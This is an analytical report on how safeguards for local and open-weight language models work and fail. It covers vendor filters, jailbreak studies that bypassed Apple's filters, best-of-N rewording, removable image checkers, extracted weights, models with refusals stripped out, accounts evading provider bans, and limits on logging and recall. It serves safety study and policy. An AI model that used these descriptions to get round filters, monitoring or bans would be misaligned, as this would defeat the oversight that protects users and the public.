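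Ready-made prompts are a fairly easy test because they don't change in response to the filter. CyCraft also used another language model to revise 50 harmful requests after each refusal. Thirteen of these attempts produced technical detail that the reviewers thought an attacker could use. The final requests were often very different from the originals, which makes it hard to judge how much harm the answers could do. The answers also came from a model that Apple advises developers not to use for writing code or as a source of facts.

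*Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* by RSAC, the company behind a large security conference, reports an attack that got past Apple's input filter, its output filter and the model's own refusals. The attack worked 76% of the time across 100 random prompts.

RSAC was concerned about an outsider who hijacks an app with access to private data, such as a fitness app with health records. The test doesn't show how easily the phone's owner could remove the filter.

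The researchers told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the attack against real people. It estimated that 100,000 to more than 1 million people were using apps the attack could affect. The estimate is very rough because RSAC based it on the number of app reviews and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

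### Harmless requests that the filter blocks

A filter that blocks too much causes trouble for app developers, who can't retrain it. In the Apple forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a respondent asks developers to send in prompts that wrongly trigger the guardrails and says work on the problem is under way. Apple says in *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) that it reduced false alarms in iOS 26.4 and was making further improvements for iOS 27.

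Some problems remained in the iOS 27 beta. The developer of a snooker app describes one in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. The filter blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", presumably because the player shares a surname with the US president. Apple's more permissive setting solved the problem for plain text, but not when the app needed the answer in a fixed data format, because Apple applies the default filter there. Apple's larger server model has no such setting, according to a complaint in the company's *Foundation Models* forum.

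These individual complaints show why a developer with no harmful purpose might look for a model without a filter, though not how often Apple's filter makes mistakes. Since June 2026, using such a model has been easier on Apple's own devices. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* explains that developers can now use other language models, including ones that run locally, through the same framework. A developer who dislikes Apple's filter can keep most of the app's code and switch to an open-weight model.

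### Google's and Microsoft's models

Google's arrangement on Android resembles Apple's. Apps reach its small Gemini Nano model through AICore, a system module with built-in safety filters, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. For ready-made functions such as summarising and rewriting text, Google (2025) describes safety training, plus classifiers that check the input and output.

Google also offers Gemini Nano in its Chrome browser, which runs on many computers whose operating systems Google doesn't control. *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, says that preventing users from seeing a model's weights or predictions on their own devices "is not feasible". The guidelines recommend filtering inappropriate output "where possible".

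The guidelines mainly address malicious websites. If an attacker controls any of the model's input, Chrome's developers must assume that the attacker controls all of its output. They must therefore treat that output as untrusted data, and can't use a model to make dangerous data safe. This seems a sensible way to protect users from outsiders, because it still works if someone gets past the model's refusals. It doesn't stop users from misusing the model themselves, and the guidelines don't claim that it does.

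Phi Silica, Microsoft's on-device model for Windows, has a filter that checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filter is on by default, and developers can choose how strict it is in each category, but the system always blocks answers in the most severe class. These categories don't obviously cover requests for exploit code. For that kind of misuse, Microsoft would have to rely on the model's training or its limited ability to write such code.

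Outsiders can't easily judge how well the filter works, because Microsoft doesn't publish evaluation results for Phi Silica. The company acknowledges that the filter may block harmless text on sensitive subjects and that filters "mitigate but do not eliminate" the risk of jailbreaks.

Microsoft first limited Phi Silica to PCs with a special AI chip, but now also offers it on some ordinary PCs with Nvidia graphics processors. Microsoft warns that having more users makes misuse more likely, and calls for strong filtering and monitoring. Microsoft must authorise developers before their apps can use the model, which gives it some control over apps but much less over what their users type.

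### Filters small enough for a phone

Llama Guard 3, the classifier in the proof-of-guardrail experiment, has more than twice as many parameters as Apple's smaller language model.

In 2024, Igor Fedorov and colleagues at Meta published a version of Llama Guard for phones. They started from a version with about 1 billion parameters, removed some of its layers, made others narrower, and then stored the weights with four bits each. Because the classifier only has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name a category, they also cut the number of tokens it can output from about 128,000 to 20. During this process, they trained the small model to imitate the 8-billion-parameter version.

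The resulting model takes up 440 MB, about a seventh of the original's size. On an ordinary Android phone's main processor, it produces its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens per second. Since a verdict is only a few tokens long, most of the delay comes before the first token.

The table shows Meta's results on its own English test.

| Classifier | F1 score | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
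|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.94 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.90 | 9.0% |
| Compressed version for phones | 0.90 | 8.4% |

Compression did not measurably worsen the filter here, but both small versions raise about twice as many false alarms as the large one. False alarms matter because most requests are harmless. If 100 of a phone owner's 10,000 requests were harmful, the compressed filter, with its false-alarm rate of 8.4%, would wrongly block about 832 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Even if it caught every harmful request, about 89% of its alarms would be false. A company could raise the threshold for blocking, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests.

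The results also depend heavily on the test. Even the 8-billion-parameter version did much worse on the real conversations in the proof-of-guardrail experiment, so a developer who chose the phone version based on Meta's figures could find that it performs worse than expected.

Checking long answers creates another delay. If an app waits for the complete answer before running the filter, the user sees nothing in the meantime. If it displays the answer as the model writes it, the filter has to run repeatedly. Microsoft says this adds a modest amount of time for Phi Silica.

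Much smaller filters can work for narrower jobs. Agyemang and colleagues tested a 1.4 MiB text-message classifier from Apple. It correctly sorted all 20 test messages into advertising and ordinary transactions, taking 13 to 52 milliseconds per message on their virtual device. But changes that a reader wouldn't notice made it misclassify 13 of the 20. Apple's message classifiers also labelled eight or nine out of ten unaltered phishing messages as transactions. Apple apparently designed them to recognise advertising, not fraud.

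### How fixes reach devices

Unlike a change to a filter on a provider's server, an update to a local filter has to reach each device.

Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions of the on-device model so far: one for operating system versions 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. People get a new version when they install the matching system update. Apple's notes for developers list the 26.4 changes under February 2026, about four months after RSAC's report. Someone who still uses iOS 26.3 doesn't have Apple's protection against the attack.

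Many people take a while to update. In January 2025, four months after releasing iOS 18, Apple reported that 76% of iPhones introduced in the previous four years were running it, which left nearly a quarter on an older version. The figure is for a different release, and people may install small updates sooner than large ones, but it gives some idea of how long an old filter can remain in use.

Apple may not always have to wait for a new operating system to update its safeguards. Agyemang and colleagues describe two ways Apple delivers some models separately from the operating system. Simon adds that the language model's filters run in their own process, so Apple could update them without changing the main model. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier began to trigger the filter around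 the time of the 26.5 releases. Faster updates would close security holes sooner, but they could break more apps without warning.

New releases can also contain old models. Agyemang and colleagues found four text-message filter files on an iPhone running iOS 16.7 that were identical to files in iOS 26.1. A company may have good reason to keep a model that works, so this doesn't mean Apple neglected a known flaw.

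Chrome updates Gemini Nano independently of the operating system. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser checks for a new version of the model when it starts, downloads the complete model in the background, and then switches to it without interrupting the user. Someone who rarely restarts the browser could therefore keep an old model for some time, although Chrome checks daily for updates to the small add-on weights used for particular tasks. Websites can't check which version of the model Chrome has, so they can't refuse to work with an outdated one.

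Google's Chrome browser also deletes the model from a device if disk space runs low, if a company's administrator disables the feature, or if the user hasn't met certain conditions for 30 days. These rules are for managing storage and eligibility, and they wouldn't remove a copy that someone had saved elsewhere.

Microsoft advises app developers to include a switch that can quickly turn off Phi Silica if they discover a safety problem. This is a good precaution for an app that regularly connects to its developer's server, but a PC that stays offline won't receive the instruction to turn the model off.

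### A filter that users could leave out

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model released in August 2022, is an early example of a filter supplied as ordinary code. Its safety checker ran after the model had produced an image. It converted the image into a list of numbers, *v*, and compared this with stored lists, *c*ᵢ, for 17 unwanted concepts. The checker blocked the image if, for any concept,

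cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ.

The left side measures how similar the two lists are, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and *t*ᵢ is the threshold for that concept. Users saw a black picture in place of a blocked one.

Javier Rando and colleagues examined the checker later in 2022. The developers had published the numbers for each concept without naming the concepts, so the researchers had to work out what each set of numbers represented. They found that the checker looked for sexual content but ignored violence and gore, and that it was easy to bypass.

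Most people who wanted unfiltered images could just remove the checker, because the model worked equally well without it. Diffusers, a popular software library for running such models, let users turn the checker off, then displayed a warning asking them not to offer unfiltered results to the public. The option had legitimate uses, since the checker sometimes blocked harmless pictures and a company with its own filter didn't need a second one. But the checker had almost no resistance to tampering by the device's owner.

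Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Some users complained that the new model was worse at depicting people. Version 2.1 followed in December with a less strict data filter. People who preferred the first version could keep using it.

### Models that owners can copy

To prevent changes to a model, a developer might first make its file hard to read, but many haven't done so. In 2021, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 41% of these, the developers had left the models unprotected. The researchers could also extract models from 66% of the apps that had some protection.

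Apple's own model files are often readable too. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and devices and found readable weights in 368, about a third. We can't tell from this figure and Sun and colleagues' whether protection has improved since 2021, because Sun and colleagues counted apps rather than files, and the Apple collection contains many copies of the same model from different products.

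Most of the models in these studies did small jobs, such as recognising faces or ranking suggestions, and had no refusals to remove, so reading them did not show that a safeguard could be removed. The findings are still relevant to a developer who plans to put a language model in an app, because someone who copies the weights can run them without the app's filter. RSAC found no way for users or apps to reach the weights of Apple's language model directly, which is better protection than many apps in the 2021 study had, but it didn't test what an owner with full control of the device could do.

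### How many people use models without refusals

Someone who wants a local model without safeguards can download an open-weight model that other people have already modified, rather than attack Apple's. In 2025, Bahrad Sokhansanj published a study of 8,608 online repositories containing language models with altered safeguards. The 20 altered models tested in the study complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for ordinary home computers.

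The number of distinct models is probably smaller, because people often upload the same model several times with different levels of compression. People can download these models without knowing how to remove refusals, so experiments on how hard it is to remove them can't predict how many people will end up with a model that doesn't refuse.

Download counts don't answer that question either. One person may download a model ten times, and an automated system may download it thousands of times. Some people try a model once and delete it. People also download models for different reasons. A novelist may want a model that will write a violent scene, and a security engineer may be tired of refusals that interfere with legitimate work.

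The evidence from commercial products has a similar gap, because CyCraft and RSAC measured how often their prompts worked, not how many users attempt anything of the kind. RSAC's finding that nobody seemed to have used its attack is mildly reassuring, but an attack on a local model may leave no trace visible to outsiders. None of these studies followed a representative group of owners to find out how many had turned off a filter or replaced a model. Most people probably keep the default settings, as they do with other software, but that is a guess.

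The companies may not know much more. Phi Silica processes prompts and answers on the PC and doesn't send them to Microsoft, so Microsoft can't use them to count the people who get around the model's filter.

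## Logging, account bans and withdrawal of a model

A company that hosts its own model receives every request and decides whether to answer the next one. Microsoft can't do this with Phi Silica, which runs on users' devices. Several safeguards depend on seeing requests and being able to refuse them, so a developer can't include those safeguards with a downloaded model.

### Logs that link requests over time

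A log helps detect misuse if it records who sent each request and someone other than the user can examine it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A systems administrator might ask either question, but the two together may be signs of a planned attack.

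Repetition can be a warning sign too. Anthropic mentions "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording a blocked request until one version works.

A PC can keep the same records, but the owner can delete them, and nobody else would normally see them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, request quotes for goods such as German-made magnetic sensors, and plan roundabout shipping routes. Anthropic concluded that the user was buying for Russian government and defence customers. It notes that the quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches each looked ordinary.

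However, the user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A good filter might have caught one of those briefings without a log. The log let investigators connect the briefings to the ordinary-looking purchases and see the whole scheme.

### Misuse spread across many accounts

A provider has to compare many customers' accounts to find people who work together. Accounts that look unrelated may share payment details, network addresses or unusual wording. The owner of a local model has only their own records, and the model's developer usually has none.

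In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, it found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. To recognise the fraud, investigators had to know that the personas belonged to one business and that it advertised its service as fully human. Anthropic's logs could help link the personas to one business, but they didn't cover its advertising.

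Companies also pass leads to one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of scammers in Cambodia that began with a tip from WhatsApp.

These cases show that logs can help expose such schemes, but not how often they do. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Its separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough analysis. A company can't report the operations it missed, and it has little reason to discuss customers it banned by mistake. Anthropic also had an interest in finding that logs help, because its misuse report argues that providers need to retain data to offer advanced biology capabilities safely.

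### Identity checks, rate limits and bans

A provider that hosts a model can demand proof of identity because it can withhold the service from anyone who refuses. Anthropic says it can require this when an account shows signs of reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Someone who already has a model's weights can run it without proving their identity. A download site could check identities, but anyone who passed could share the file with others.

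People also get around identity checks on hosted models. According to Anthropic, resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use access keys stolen from real customers. Anthropic attributes the largest operation of this kind to the Chinese company Alibaba, and says Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train its own Qwen models. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way.

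At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 860 a day, which might not stand out among busy software developers. Anthropic had to link the accounts to stop the operation, and when it banned one group of nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

A rate limit requires a point that every request must pass through. It matters because a safeguard that usually works can still fail if someone tries often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

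1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of success, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 give about 63%. A provider can stop an account after 100 attempts, but a PC that completes one every ten seconds can be left running to make 8,640 in a day, which raises the chance above 99.9%. These figures are rough because real attempts aren't independent.

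A ban works only if the user has an account to close and the provider can recognise them when they open another. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biology researchers access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. The operator regained access within days. The platform also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A ban can therefore delay people and cost them money without stopping them, especially if they have good alternatives.

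Users whose requests are refused by a hosted model have alternatives, including local models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

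The user's other reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, which partly used open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines. OpenAI didn't establish whether one of these models replaced ChatGPT in the campaign against Takaichi. The posts it found got very little attention, and none of the campaign's YouTube videos it examined had more than four views.

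OpenAI learned about this only because the user came back to have reports edited. If the user had edited the reports with a local model too, OpenAI would have had nothing to investigate.

### Changing a filter and withdrawing a model

A provider can change a classifier quickly only if it has examples of new attacks and controls the program that every request goes through. A hosted provider can find the examples in its own traffic. When Anthropic responded to the attack that Amazon researchers had reported, the new classifier applied to every Fable 5 user. The developer of a local model may never hear about an attack unless someone reports it, and an owner who wants to keep using the attack can refuse the update.

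If a provider can't fix a problem quickly enough, it can withdraw the model. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, reports that Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's statement cited the US government. The company restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

A developer that publishes weights can take down its own download page, but existing copies keep working. This is a serious disadvantage if the model turns out to be dangerous. Many owners nevertheless want copies that keep working, because Anthropic's withdrawal affected customers who had done nothing wrong.

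### Servers that hide prompts from their operator

Keeping logs for safety conflicts with some customers' need for privacy. Banks and law firms often want zero data retention, meaning the provider deletes their prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic launched its Mythos-class models with a requirement to keep this data for 30 days. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the requirement would be unpopular but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after launch.

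Private server inference goes further than deleting data after processing. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is supposed to stop even the provider from reading prompts while the model processes them. The user's device checks the server's attestation before sending anything.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for its devices. In outline, it works like this:

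1. Apple records the measurement of each version of the server software in a public log. It can add entries to this log but can't secretly change old ones.
2. The user's device encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed version can read it.
3. An outside company relays the request, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
4. The server deletes the request after answering. It has no general-purpose logging tool, so only types of records that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server.

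If Apple tried to send one user's requests to a server running special software, the user's device would not send them unless that software appeared in the public log. Outside researchers can also inspect the published software. However, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Apple has published only some of the source code. Researchers couldn't rebuild the exact programs from it, so they couldn't confirm that Apple's servers ran the code they had read.

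Apple's newer arrangements are harder to check. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rebuilt Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and Nvidia processors. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) says users will largely have to rely on Apple's assurances about its security until the company opens this part of the system to outside inspection.

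Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. A user's device verifies the attestation of the server it connects to, and Google's servers verify one another before passing on data. The original design discarded the user's data at the end of each session. Google didn't publish the source code, but it released a summary of a review by the security company NCC Group. The reviewers concluded that the design strongly limited the exposure of user data unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it.

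Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) presented a way to keep protected data between sessions. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes the purpose as giving assistants continuity across a person's devices. A safety classifier inside the TEE could in principle use the stored data to detect misuse over time, but that isn't Google's stated purpose.

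Anthropic published a design for confidential inference, its term for this approach, in a 2025 paper with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The paper distinguishes the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that supplies the computers. According to Irregular, the aim is to protect the weights as well as users' data. Attestation lets both stay encrypted until an approved program in the TEE needs them. The paper sets out principles for such systems, so what a given system logged would depend on who built it.

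A provider that can't read prompts can still block a device, limit requests, replace a filter or withdraw the model. A filter can also run inside the TEE, as Meta's does when it checks AI summaries of WhatsApp messages. But a filter that examines one message at a time can't detect a pattern across many, and the provider's investigators can't read the conversation that triggered an alert.

Apple's system hides who sent each request, which makes requests especially hard to link. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple's fraud detection uses eight bits of undisclosed information when a device obtains permission to use the service. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, which is enough for a rough risk score but not for a record of what someone has asked.

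OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes recovering some of the lost information through Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a business customer's related requests. The customer stores the data itself, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the details. OpenAI hadn't published the technical details when it previewed the system in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

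This could work well for a company that wants to catch a dishonest employee. But if the customer is planning an attack, the full alert goes to the attacker, and OpenAI has to decide on a ban without reading the evidence. Customers can share their data when they appeal, but a guilty customer has little reason to do so.

The LessWrong essay raises the opposite concern, that a provider able to see messages that meet certain criteria could later widen those criteria. It therefore calls for public reports that outsiders can verify on how often companies use such exceptions.

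### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

A developer could try to restore oversight of a local model by having the device report suspicious requests. The closest precedent is Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to detect known images of child sexual abuse on iPhones:

1. Before uploading a photo to Apple's iCloud service, the phone would compute a hash designed to stay the same if someone resized or slightly edited the picture.
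2. The phone would compare this with a disguised list of hashes of known abuse images, without learning whether there was a match.
3. It would upload the encrypted result with the photo. Apple could read the results for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches.
4. An Apple employee would then check the matches and report confirmed cases to the US clearing house for such material.

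Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to be below one in a trillion per year. It assumed that at most one innocent photo in a million would match by accident. Someone with a million photos would then expect about one false match, and would be extremely unlikely to reach the 30 needed to flag an account. But this calculation covers only accidental matches. Within weeks, researchers had extracted an early version of the hashing program from Apple's software and produced unrelated images with the same hash. Apple replied that the version wasn't final and that its servers would run a second check.

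In October 2021, Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and 11 other security researchers published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a critique of scanning on people's own devices. They argued that once a phone can search private files and report the results, only a policy decision limits what it searches for. A government could demand additions to the list of search targets, and users couldn't tell what was on it. Criminals could study the scanner on their own phones to learn how to avoid it, and attackers might exploit its access to other users' private data.

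Apple addressed some of these concerns by saying it would give every phone the same list and include only images supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. It also promised to refuse government demands to add other material. These measures would have made secret additions harder, but Apple couldn't guarantee that it would defy every future law.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, defended the idea of scanning on the device in 2022. They argued that the risks depend on the details of each design, and saw no reason why it couldn't be safe in many situations. Supporters could also point out that many offenders don't take precautions. In 2020, Facebook, which scanned for child sexual abuse images, made more than 20 million reports to the US clearing house, while Apple made 265. Many reports concern copies of the same image,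 so they don't correspond to 20 million offenders, but scanning clearly finds a lot of material.

Apple postponed its plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, it largely accepted the critics' argument, telling a child-safety group that scanning for one kind of content could enable mass surveillance. It kept a separate feature that detects nudity in messages to children and warns the child without reporting anything to Apple.

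Reports from a local language model would be harder to defend than Apple's plan. Apple intended to look for copies of known images, but a monitor for a language model would have to judge new text, which leads to many more mistakes, as Llama Guard's false alarms show. Apple's plan also covered only photos on their way to its cloud, so people could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos. But people often choose a local model to keep their conversations on the device.

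Such a monitor would probably catch some careless users. But even if a provider required it on every device that connects to its services, a determined owner could avoid it by staying offline, and people who weren't misusing their models would lose the most privacy.

### Whether powerful models should stay on servers

Because a provider can't monitor or recall a downloaded model, some researchers want developers to keep the most capable models on servers until they can show that release is safe. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose several levels of openness, chosen for each model based on evidence about its risks. They don't oppose open weights in general, which they expect to benefit research and people in countries with less access to AI.

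Özcan and colleagues argue mainly that release is irreversible. A developer can later publish a safe model it has kept on its servers, but it can't take back a dangerous one it has published. They acknowledge that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models when they wrote, but they warn against waiting for it, because by then the weights would have spread too far to contain.

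They also note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This is a weakness of any voluntary system, including the one they propose. A cautious developer gives up the benefits of release, and the public may still face much the same risk.

*AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) presents the case for local models, while accepting that they undermine most existing forms of oversight. With local models, hospitals can process patients' records without sending them to another company, and lawyers don't have to worry that a provider's logs will expose confidential advice. Owners also don't depend on a provider that might raise its prices, change its rules or discontinue a model. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5, a year after the paper was published, illustrates this last risk.

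Private server inference could satisfy many people who are mainly worried about privacy. It does much less for those who worry about depending on a few powerful companies, because the provider still decides who may use the model and what it will answer, and a government can pressure the provider.

Sokhansanj argues that local AI can help activists organise without surveillance by companies or governments. This is an important benefit, but local AI gives the same privacy to governments that persecute activists. The effort OpenAI uncovered against Chinese dissidents also used local models.

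Supporters of open weights often add that a new release does little harm if comparable models are already available. The strength of this argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

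If those estimates are right, keeping a model on servers delays the spread of its abilities by months rather than years. Even a few months can be valuable if software companies use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. The delay ends when other developers catch up, and they may be less cautious.

The argument from comparable models doesn't apply to an open-weight model that is clearly more capable than all earlier ones. It can also mislead when improvements are small. If every developer compares its model only with the latest release, each step may seem harmless even though ten of them add up to a large increase in what anyone can do with a downloaded model.
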